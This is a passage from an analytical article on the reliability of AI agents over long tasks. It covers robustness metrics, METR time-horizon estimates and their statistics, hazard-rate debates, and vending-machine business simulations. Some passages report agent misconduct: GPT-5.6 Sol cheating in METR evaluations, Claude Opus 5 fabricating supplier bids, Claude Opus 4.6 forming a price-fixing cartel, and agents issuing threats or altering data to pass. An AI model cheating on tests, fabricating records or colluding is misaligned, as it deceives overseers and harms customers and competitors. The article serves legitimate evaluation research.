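An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The same formula applies to format changes, such as a departure time of "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", and to paraphrased instructions. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations.

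The ratio compares totals, so an agent would still score 1 if a disturbance made it fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes a similar criticism of pass^k and uses paired statistical tests on repeated runs to find the individual tasks where consistency changed.

The table summarises the tracker's scores for the 15 agents, including two measures of how well agents judge their own success.

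| Measure | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Format changes | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that most agents handle technical failures well. The fault test was milder than its headline rate of 20% suggests, however. According to the published pseudocode, the software around each tool makes 20% of calls fail but then retries them itself, up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent sees a failure only if all three retries fail, which happens in

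$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2.1\%$$

of calls. On a task with ten calls, only about 19% of runs would contain any failure that the agent had to deal with. Without the automatic retries, 89% would. If the experiments ran as the pseudocode describes, the near-perfect scores are weak evidence that agents can cope with failing tools.

Paraphrases did more harm. Most leading models lost little accuracy on *τ-bench*, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that *τ-bench*'s airline system allows only a few sensible actions, which limits the damage from a misreading. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may run a different web search, and its later steps build on those results.

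Some of the loss may come from the paraphrases themselves. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase asks for the population of Paris, which gives away two steps of the answer. Since paraphrasing can change how much information a task contains, other paraphrases could probably leave some out.

Random variation also lowers these scores, because the formula discards any improvement above 1. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) addresses this by measuring how much scores change under identical reruns as well as under altered prompts. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole paraphrase effect, because it should also lower the scores for faults and format changes, and those are clearly higher than the paraphrase scores.

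### Confidence and rule-breaking

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that its answer was right. Calibration measures how closely confidence matches the success rate. If an agent is 90% confident in each of ten answers and six are right, the gap is 30 percentage points and the calibration score is 0.7. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so random confidence ratings would score 0.5 on average.

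An agent can be well calibrated but bad at distinguishing its successes from its failures. If an agent succeeds on 80% of its jobs and reports 80% confidence after every one, its calibration is perfect, but its reports don't help the company using it find the failed jobs.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, although most models remained badly overconfident on *τ-bench*. Discrimination generally improved on *τ-bench* but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent in the tracker, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

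Safety has a narrow meaning in this work, covering how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how serious the worst violation is. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each run and rates any violations. With $S_{\text{comp}}$ for the share of tasks without a violation and $1 - S_{\text{harm}}$ for the average severity of the violations that occur,

$$\text{Risk} = (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

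The safety score is one minus this risk. Recent models broke far fewer rules. The most common violations on *τ-bench* were wrong charges and refunds. But an agent can score high and still behave unacceptably. If it deleted a customer database in one task out of 100 and broke no other rule, it would score 0.99, even with the highest severity weight. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because averaging can hide rare disasters.

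### How much reliability has improved

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Over 24 months of model releases, it rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

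Reliability improves less than accuracy across the agents in the tracker, but the gap is much smaller than it looks from the raw scores, because reliability starts higher. The agent with the lowest overall reliability has an accuracy of 16.7% but scores 0.92 for robustness, which leaves little room for improvement. From that agent to the one with the highest overall reliability, the overall reliability score rises only from 0.69 to 0.87. The shortfall from perfect reliability therefore falls by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13, while the failure rate falls by 70%, from 83.3% to 25.4%.

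Rabanser and colleagues note in their post that agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years if the current trend continued in a straight line. They consider this unrealistic because they expect raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as raising it from 90% to 99%.

### The objection that reliability is only capability

An agent that completed every task would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence. Separate measures of reliability might then be unnecessary, since making agents more capable would eventually make them reliable too. The tracker's data seem to support this view, with a correlation of about 0.92 between accuracy and overall reliability across its 15 agents.

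Part of that correlation is built into the score. For predictability, the overall score uses the Brier score, which compares the agent's confidence $c_i$ with the outcome $y_i$ (1 for success, 0 for failure) over $N$ tasks:

$$P_{\text{brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its predictability score equals its accuracy. It would raise its reliability score by solving more tasks, even if it learned nothing about its own limits. Predictability also accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the highest and lowest overall scores in the tracker. The overall score is therefore less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues intend, and the correlation between the two is weak evidence that improving capability also improves reliability.

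In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues answer that the objection is correct only as accuracy approaches 100%. They expect agents to remain far from that level on realistic tasks because developers keep making harder tests. Below it, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, as the steady and variable agents do.

If an agent's accuracy, meaning its average success rate, is $a$, the formula for outcome consistency gives a score of at least $(2a-1)^2$. At 80% accuracy, the score can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so accuracy is a poor guide to consistency. At 99%, the score must be at least 0.96, so measuring consistency separately adds almost no information.

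The tracker shows such differences between agents with moderate accuracy. One agent with 50.3% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.55 and an overall reliability of 0.80. Another, with 52.8% accuracy, has a higher consistency of 0.73 but a lower overall reliability, also 0.73, because it is worse at handling disturbances and judging its own success. The reply is therefore right about current agents on these benchmarks, though a single reliability score leaves out some of the same information as a single success rate.

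High accuracy might also make unpredictable failures tolerable. Rabanser and colleagues write in their post that agents doing high-stakes work alone would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. In 10,000 jobs, 99% accuracy leaves 100 failures and 99.9% leaves ten. Whether ten are acceptable depends on how severe they are, since deleting a database does more harm than misfiling a record.

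### What the tests leave out of long tasks

Testing agents with paraphrases and format changes mostly extends the idea of invariance from image classification. A reworded request, for example, should lead to the same booking. A failed tool call requires a little more, because the agent has to try again or find another source. Unlike the changes in the experiments on plans, none of these disturbances makes the original plan unworkable.

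The tasks are also short. The tests allowed ten minutes for a GAIA task and five for a *τ-bench* task, and tasks at the hardest GAIA level start at about six steps. Runs this short leave little room for repeated compaction or for mistakes to stay hidden for hours. The safety measure tests whether an agent follows the airline's rules, but only during one brief conversation. An agent could score well on every measure and still lose the twelve unresolved customer records or alter the payments tables at step 173.

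Measures of consistency between runs would miss some of these failures even on longer tasks. If the migration agent forgot the twelve records after every compaction, all five runs would fail in the same way and the agent's outcome consistency would be 1. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistency measures would have caught the problems of Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose persona changed during long conversations in 2023. But their measures compare one run with another, while detecting such a change requires comparing the beginning of a run with its end.

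Rabanser and colleagues leave longer tasks to future work. They note that existing benchmarks last minutes and call for measures of how errors accumulate, how far an agent's record departs from the true state, and whether an agent can resume properly from a saved point.

Repeating a long task also takes a lot of agent time. Five runs of a ten-hour task take 50 hours, even without paraphrases or faults, and an agent that succeeds in all five could still have a true success rate as low as 55%. A tester could save time by restoring the environment and the agent's history at a chosen point and repeating only what follows, as Hu and colleagues did with failed desktop runs. Starting the migration many times from step 120, just after compaction, would show how often the agent notices the missing records without repeating the first 24 batches.

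## What success rates against task length reveal

Repeating one long task many times is slow, so most of the evidence about long tasks comes from agents that attempt many tasks of different lengths. METR relates an agent's success to the time humans need for each task, and summarises the result as a 50% time horizon, the task length at which it predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Researchers have since tried to infer more from the same data, including whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

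### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. The original set had 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, took seconds, and the longest took 30 hours.

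Each agent then attempts every task about eight times, or six in METR's more recent rounds. A program marks each run as a success or a failure, and METR fits a curve to the results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes humans a time $t$. The agent's 50% horizon, $h$, is the task length at which $p$ is one half, and the slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls around that point. The curve is called log-logistic because it is an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of $t$.

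According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours. METR also counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent parts, so it treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The customer-record migration might count as fairly short, since its forty batches are nearly the same job. The horizon therefore covers work such as debugging, where each fix reveals a new problem, but largely leaves out the long repetition that made models lose track of a running sum.

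### Values at the edge of the task set

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task set.

The main difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the task set to 228 in Time Horizon 1.1, but only 31 of those tasks take eight hours or more. Humans had completed just five of the 31 under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the others. In a research note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry calculated that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. Because of these errors,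 the tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than their listed lengths. Barry's rough correction would lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but he could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

A few tasks can also change the result. Without the tasks METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because this excludes a few machine-learning problems on which it did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects the difference mostly shows how much a few tasks matter.

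Time horizons also depend on the kind of work and on whose time METR measures. METR (2026) reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that hired programmers took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. At those ratios, a task that takes a hired programmer two hours would take someone who knows the code between 7 and 24 minutes.

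METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the result depended on how it handled runs in which the agent cheated. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. R&D World lists the estimates under three rules for handling these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
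| Discard the runs | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding the runs does not solve the problem, because it removes data from some of the most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. OpenAI had given METR access to the model, and METR's post required OpenAI's review and approval.

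For long-horizon robustness, it is right to follow the usual rule and count a run as a failure when the agent breaks the rules of its task, because that agent has not kept to its goal. The migration agent, for example, fails if it alters the payments tables to get a batch accepted. But a horizon of 11.3 hours then combines two weaknesses, since some runs failed because the agent couldn't do the work and others because it did something it was not allowed to do.

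*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with results for public models on work related to AI research. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff judged that none of the new AI evaluations designed by models were useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

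A long horizon on tasks that a program can grade is therefore weak evidence about work that requires judgment. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

### Why the 50% horizon is not a robustness score

Suppose two agents both have a 50% horizon of four hours. One has a constant hazard rate, so its success halves with every further four hours. The other follows METR's log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8. Their 80% horizons are

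$$240 \times \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 77 \text{ minutes} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 240 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/0.8} \approx 42 \text{ minutes}$$

The two agents differ at every length except four hours.

| | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 10-minute tasks | 97% | 93% |
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 84% | 75% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 50% | 50% |
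| Success on 16-hour tasks | 6% | 25% |
| 80% horizon | 77 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 46 seconds |

The 50% horizon doesn't help a company choose between these two agents. A company that needs dependable work on short jobs would prefer the agent with constant hazard. A company that can check results and discard failures might prefer the other, which completes four times as many 16-hour tasks.

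The agents that Kwa and colleagues tested had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.77 and 1. Both horizons doubled roughly every 205 days between 2019 and early 2025, so the ratio between them hardly changed.

An agent's estimated 50% horizon can fall when it makes fewer mistakes. Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded in every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. This happens because the logistic curve puts success on very easy tasks at almost 100%. A few failures on those tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. Barry found that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

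METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The horizon also doesn't show how much success varies between runs of the same task. Among tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 therefore falls between the steady agent and the variable agent.

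The horizon doesn't measure recovery from errors either. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later model from OpenAI. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of its runs and o1 in two, but o1 gave up too early in 16 and GPT-4 in eight. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, since o1 failed on harder tasks. Even so, better recovery may be one reason horizons grew, while giving up too early became more common among the remaining failures.

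### Whether the hazard declines during a task

Ord's 2025 analysis found that a constant hazard fitted METR's data well. Ord called this evidence "merely suggestive" and offered the model as a baseline from which to measure departures. Hamilton (2026) then measured such a departure with the Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, the shape $\kappa$:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

The scale $s$ sets how long tasks can be before success becomes unlikely. The hazard is constant if $\kappa = 1$, falls over time if $\kappa$ is below 1, and rises if $\kappa$ is above 1. For example, with $\kappa = 0.6$ the hazard after four hours is 57% of the hazard after one hour.

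Hamilton's estimate of $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for the human professionals. He saw this as good news for long tasks, because an agent that gets through the early part would be less likely to fail later. Ord accepted the finding in February 2026 and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis, mainly because the estimate was significantly below 1 for every model. If $\kappa$ is below 1, agents would do better than the constant-hazard model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

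The Weibull curve and METR's own log-logistic curve were each the better fit for seven models. They agree where most of the data are but not at high success rates, where Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart on tasks that agents fail once in 10,000 attempts would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

Zhao disputes the inference because METR observes each task at only one length. A mix of easy and hard tasks can therefore make a constant hazard seem to fall. He proves that any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. When he simulated such a mixture and fitted a Weibull curve to it, the estimate was $\kappa = 0.53$, which looks like a strongly declining hazard.

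The same curve could even come from a rising hazard. If an agent's success drops sharply beyond a certain length on each kind of task, and these lengths range from minutes to days, its success rate averaged over many tasks declines smoothly and slowly. Zhao shows that a log-logistic curve with slope $\beta$ is compatible with any within-task Weibull shape $k \geq \beta$. A slope of 0.8 therefore allows a falling, constant or rising hazard.

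The human figure of 0.37 has the same weakness. Hamilton suggests that people are better than agents at correcting errors, but the figure could also reflect differences between people. In the original data, 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. If people who lacked the right background failed early, the measured hazard would fall even if no one became more reliable during the task.

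### How repeated runs help

METR runs each agent several times on each task, and Zhao's method uses information from these repetitions that the success curve leaves out.

1. For tasks of a given length, count how often a single run succeeds, and how often two runs of the same task both succeed. The second number is pass^2.
2. Treat the two runs as one longer trial. Both must survive the same task, so together they face twice its total hazard, no matter how hard the task is.
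3. Compare pass^2 with the success rate of single runs on tasks twice as long. If the hazard is constant, doubling the length also doubles the total hazard, and the two numbers should agree.
4. If the hazard rises, the longer task carries more than twice the total hazard, so its success rate should be lower than pass^2. If the hazard falls, it should be higher.

Suppose half of one-hour tasks are easy for the agent, which succeeds at 79% of them, and half are hard, with a success rate of 12.5%. The table shows what happens when the hazard falls ($k = 0.5$), stays constant or rises ($k = 2$). The mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths.

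| Hazard within a task | One run of a 1-hour task | Two runs of a 1-hour task both succeed | One run of a 2-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 46% | 32% | 39% |
| Constant | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Rises | 46% | 32% | 20% |

The difference in difficulty affects both sides of the comparison in the same way, so it no longer distorts the result. In general, pass^2 at length $t$ equals the success rate of a single run at length $2^{1/k}t$. Zhao estimates $1/k$ from the distance between the two curves. An estimate above 1 indicates a falling hazard, and one below 1 indicates a rising hazard.

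In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 83% of the sets of METR runs by one agent on one task were all successes or all failures. If tasks of the same length were equally hard and the runs were independent, we would expect about 60%. For GPT-5 in the older data, Zhao's estimate of $1/k$ is about 0.30. Two runs of a one-hour task therefore both succeeded about as often as one run of a 74-minute task. Under a constant hazard, the equivalent single task would be two hours long.

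### What Zhao found, and under what conditions

Zhao applied the method to both public releases of METR's data, Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1. The main analyses covered several hundred combinations of model and method, and the 95% interval for $1/k$ did not lie entirely above 1 in any of them. The data therefore give no support for a declining hazard, though Zhao stresses that this does not show that none exists.

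Some results go further for the leading models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The table counts the models whose interval lies entirely below 1, as expected if the hazard rises.

| Runs and tasks compared | Older data (1.0) | Newer data (1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that humans completed under timed conditions | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
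| Only tasks with estimated human times | Not available | 0 of 6 |

Runs that start together may share a server fault or other conditions, so they may succeed or fail together for reasons unrelated to the task. That would raise pass^2 and look like a rising hazard. To guard against this error, Zhao compared only runs that started in different batches. In the older data, the results for all five leading models (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) still pointed to a rising hazard.

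In the newer data, the conclusion depends on whether METR measured or estimated the human times. When Zhao used only tasks with measured times, no leading model's interval excluded a constant hazard. This could be because those tasks are a different mix or because the estimated times contain errors, and Zhao's analysis doesn't settle which. The releases also share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests.

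All of these results depend on assumptions that the data can't verify. Difficulty must vary as much among short tasks as among long ones, the overall curve must really be log-logistic, and METR's decisions to rerun tasks and the exclusion of faulty runs must both be unrelated to how the agents did.

The strongest assumption is that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. But a two-hour debugging problem may be harder from the first minute. If difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time, pass^2 will exceed the success rate at twice the length, even though nothing changes during any run. Zhao acknowledges that METR's data fit this explanation as well as the explanation that errors build up.

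The work is a new preprint by a single author, who reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, and that he checked the proofs and results himself. The central argument about two runs is short enough for a reader to verify. The evidence that the hazard rises is much less secure than the argument against inferring that it falls.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

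Nguyen and Fithian's analysis gives an independent reason to doubt that human time translates evenly into difficulty for agents. They estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 models and compared this with the time humans needed. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

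This flat stretch probably reflects which tasks METR happened to include between 2 and 30 minutes long. If it were read as a survival curve, it would mean that agents almost never fail between minute 2 and minute 30 of a task. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than a version of METR's method did, with most of the improvement for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could also level off or jump among tasks longer than any in the current set.

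Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, examined how differences between tasks affect the 80% horizon. This horizon could mean either the task length at which an agent completes a task of typical difficulty 80% of the time, or the length at which it succeeds in 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated 21 minutes by the first definition and less than one minute by the second, compared with METR's published figure of 15 minutes. He concluded that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long.

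METR's staff replied that their curve already includes hard and easy tasks at each length, so it is closer to the second definition. Moss conceded that he had been wrong to equate METR's value with the first, though he doubted that it matched the second either. A statistician who works with METR also built a model that allows for differences in difficulty, and its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that Moss's horizons were so short because Moss's method treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. It is therefore disputed whether allowing for difficulty should lengthen or shorten METR's 80% horizons.

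### The same task at several lengths

The direct way to measure how the hazard changes is to run one task at several lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) partly does this, with 10,664 runs on families of artificial tasks with controlled lengths. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task family, the success rate fell by a constant factor for each unit of added length, as expected under a constant hazard. In the others, strong models were nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model. But the paper compared constant-factor decline only with a threshold and a straight line, so a hazard that rose or fell gently could still have counted as constant.

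In Serval's ledger experiment, one kind of error became more frequent during the run on one of two computers, while another kind of error did not. A single hazard rate may therefore be too simple even for one agent on one task.

A stronger test would combine several task lengths with repeated runs and planted errors, as Zhao proposes. A tester who stops the migration after 10, 20 or 40 batches should give the agent the full assignment each time, without warning it of the stop, because an agent that expects only ten batches may plan differently. The tester should also shuffle the batches between runs, in case the later ones are harder. The table extends the earlier constant-hazard prediction to falling and rising hazards, again assuming that the agent gets through ten batches in 90% of runs.

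| Hazard during the task | 10 batches | 20 batches | 40 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls ($k = 0.6$) | 90% | 85% | 79% |
| Constant | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| Rises ($k = 1.5$) | 90% | 74% | 43% |

A hundred runs at each length would probably be enough to tell the falling hazard from the rising one, but not to reliably tell either from a constant hazard. The tester would also need to repeat the experiment with several kinds of task, since the answer may differ between them.

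Planting errors, such as a batch with telephone numbers in the wrong format, would help the tester explain the result. If the agent repairs early errors more often than late ones, its success could fall faster and faster even though it makes new mistakes at a constant rate. If a planted error makes later, unrelated mistakes more common, the tester could correct the database and the agent's history separately to find out whether the extra mistakes come from the faulty records or from self-conditioning on the text that describes them.

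## Long simulations and reports from deployed agents

Running a business is open-ended, unlike migrating a database, which is finished after the last batch. Evidence about open-ended work comes from simulations that cover months of business and from reports about agents with real e-mail accounts, files and servers. Both are closer to ordinary use than keeping a running sum or a ledger, but so much happens at once that it is harder to tell why an agent failed.

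### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It looks for suppliers with a search engine, orders by e-mail and waits a few days for the goods. When asked, a second agent standing in for a human worker fills the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. Simulated customers buy less when prices are high, and demand also varies with the weather and the day of the week.

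Each tool call moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, counting cash and the wholesale value of unsold stock.

None of the decisions is difficult, but most runs use about 25 million tokens, and the model's context holds only the latest 30,000. The harness provides a notepad and two other data stores where the agent can save information. Each model had five runs, and one person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours.

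| | Mean net worth | Net worth in the worst run | Fewest units sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human, one attempt | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

Claude's average was well above the human result, but its net worth grew in only three of its five runs. In its worst run it sold nothing and lost $24, equal to 12 daily fees. Backlund and Petersson expect people to vary much less between attempts. This is plausible, but one human attempt isn't enough to show it, and they rely partly on the participant's opinion that bankruptcy would have been very unlikely.

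### How the 2025 runs collapsed

The collapses usually began with a small false belief. Agents saw the expected delivery date in a supplier's confirmation and assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had already arrived. They told the worker to fill the machine and received an error. Checking again a few hours later would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for other explanations.

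In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent also misremembered a rule and believed that ten days without sales would end the business. It declared the business closed, mistook the continuing $2 fee for theft and addressed a report to the FBI. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in prose instead of making them, and did nothing else for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action over goods that had in fact arrived, and shortened the deadline it gave the supplier from 30 days to one second.

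In such a run, the first failure is one of state, because the agent is wrong about its stock. The plan then fails when the agent doesn't check the stock again, and sometimes the agent ends by abandoning its goal. The final balance doesn't show which of these failures occurred. Agents rarely recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash announced that its business had failed, and more than 800 messages later it noticed that the delivery e-mail was dated after its attempt to restock. It then filled the machine and made some sales.

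Backlund and Petersson conclude that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns. Across nine models, the average day on which sales stopped was only weakly correlated (0.17) with the average day on which the context filled up, and GPT-4o mini did better with a context of 10,000 tokens than with 60,000. These results are evidence against the idea that the models struggled because their input was long, but much weaker evidence against forgetting. Once the context is full, every new message pushes out an old one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling on average 51 days after its context filled up, so it could well have lost something it needed. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because two of the nine models stopped selling, on average, before their context was full.

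Self-conditioning may have kept the collapses going. After several legal threats, Haiku's context consisted largely of them, so the most likely continuation was another threat. Testing this would require restarting a collapsed run with the threats removed and the stock unchanged, which Backlund and Petersson did not do.

### Whether the collapses persist

All of these models are now old. Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson work for, has since released a second version of the test. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who want refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

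In February 2026, Futurism reported averages of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives a record average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, which it attributes to a competitive version of the simulation. Andon Labs estimates that a person with a strong strategy could make about $63,000, so the record is about 18% of that estimate.

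These balances would be hard to reach if most runs still failed in the first weeks. But an average doesn't show whether any single run failed. Five runs that average $8,000 might all end near that figure, or four might end with $10,000 and one with $0.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer and more detailed simulation, puts one agent in charge of 20 vending machines in factories, offices, housing estates and other places for 180 simulated days. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and chooses from 1,372 products. Orders go to a shared warehouse, and moving stock from there to a machine costs 35 yuan per machine per day. Shi and colleagues based demand on six months of sales records from a real vending company. They also wrote a conventional program that runs the same business by estimating demand from the last 30 days and restocking weekly.

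| | Mean final net assets, in thousands of yuan | Standard deviation between runs, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 11% |
| Conventional program | 211 | 1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 46% |

Each model had three runs, and all 15 ended with more than the starting capital. Total collapse therefore seems much less common than in 2025, though the failure rate could still be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence).

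Better models may not be the only reason. Every morning, *AutoVend* gives the agent a report on its cash, warehouse stock and stock in transit. An agent that reads this report is unlikely to think an order has arrived when it hasn't, the mistake that began the 2025 collapses. Running an older model in the same simulation, or a current one without the line on stock in transit, would show how much the report helps.

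Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the conventional program, with 47% more assets. Comparison with the program is an imperfect test of long-horizon robustness, because the program uses well-established formulas for controlling stock. A model could do worse by forecasting demand badly, even if it never lost track of anything. The small variation in the program's results is more informative. It suggests that the simulation adds little randomness, and so that most of the variation in Kimi K3's results comes from its own decisions and their consequences.

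### Smaller failures in current models

Shi and colleagues describe failures that lower profits without ending the business. On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 saw that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total and sent 49 restocking orders. The software rejected all of them because the products ordered were out of stock. The agent had an accurate total but had not checked the stock of each product, which its plan depended on.

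In another run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times in about a month, although some of them had not sold in that time. It held 2,158 units of one of the unsold products and ordered 80 more. The warehouse records were correct and available throughout, so this looks like a failure of plan, in which the agent repeats a decision after the reason for it no longer applies.

GLM-5.3-Flash recovered from an error without learning from it. On day 163 it tried four times to allocate four units of a product when only three were left, then corrected the number and succeeded. On day 168 it made the same four impossible requests and the same correction. Agents in the recovery experiments also tended to change their next action without changing the belief behind it.

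Daily growth was lower in days 136 to 165 than in days 16 to 45 in 13 of the 15 runs. An accumulation of mistakes, such as unsellable stock, could explain this, but so could changes in demand due to holidays and weather. Shi and colleagues point out that comparing two periods can't identify the cause. They selected the individual cases to illustrate types of failure, so the cases don't show how common each type is.

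### Profit by doubtful means

A high balance in Vending-Bench 2 can also reflect misconduct. According to TechRepublic, Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids during its record-setting run. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel when it competed against other agents.

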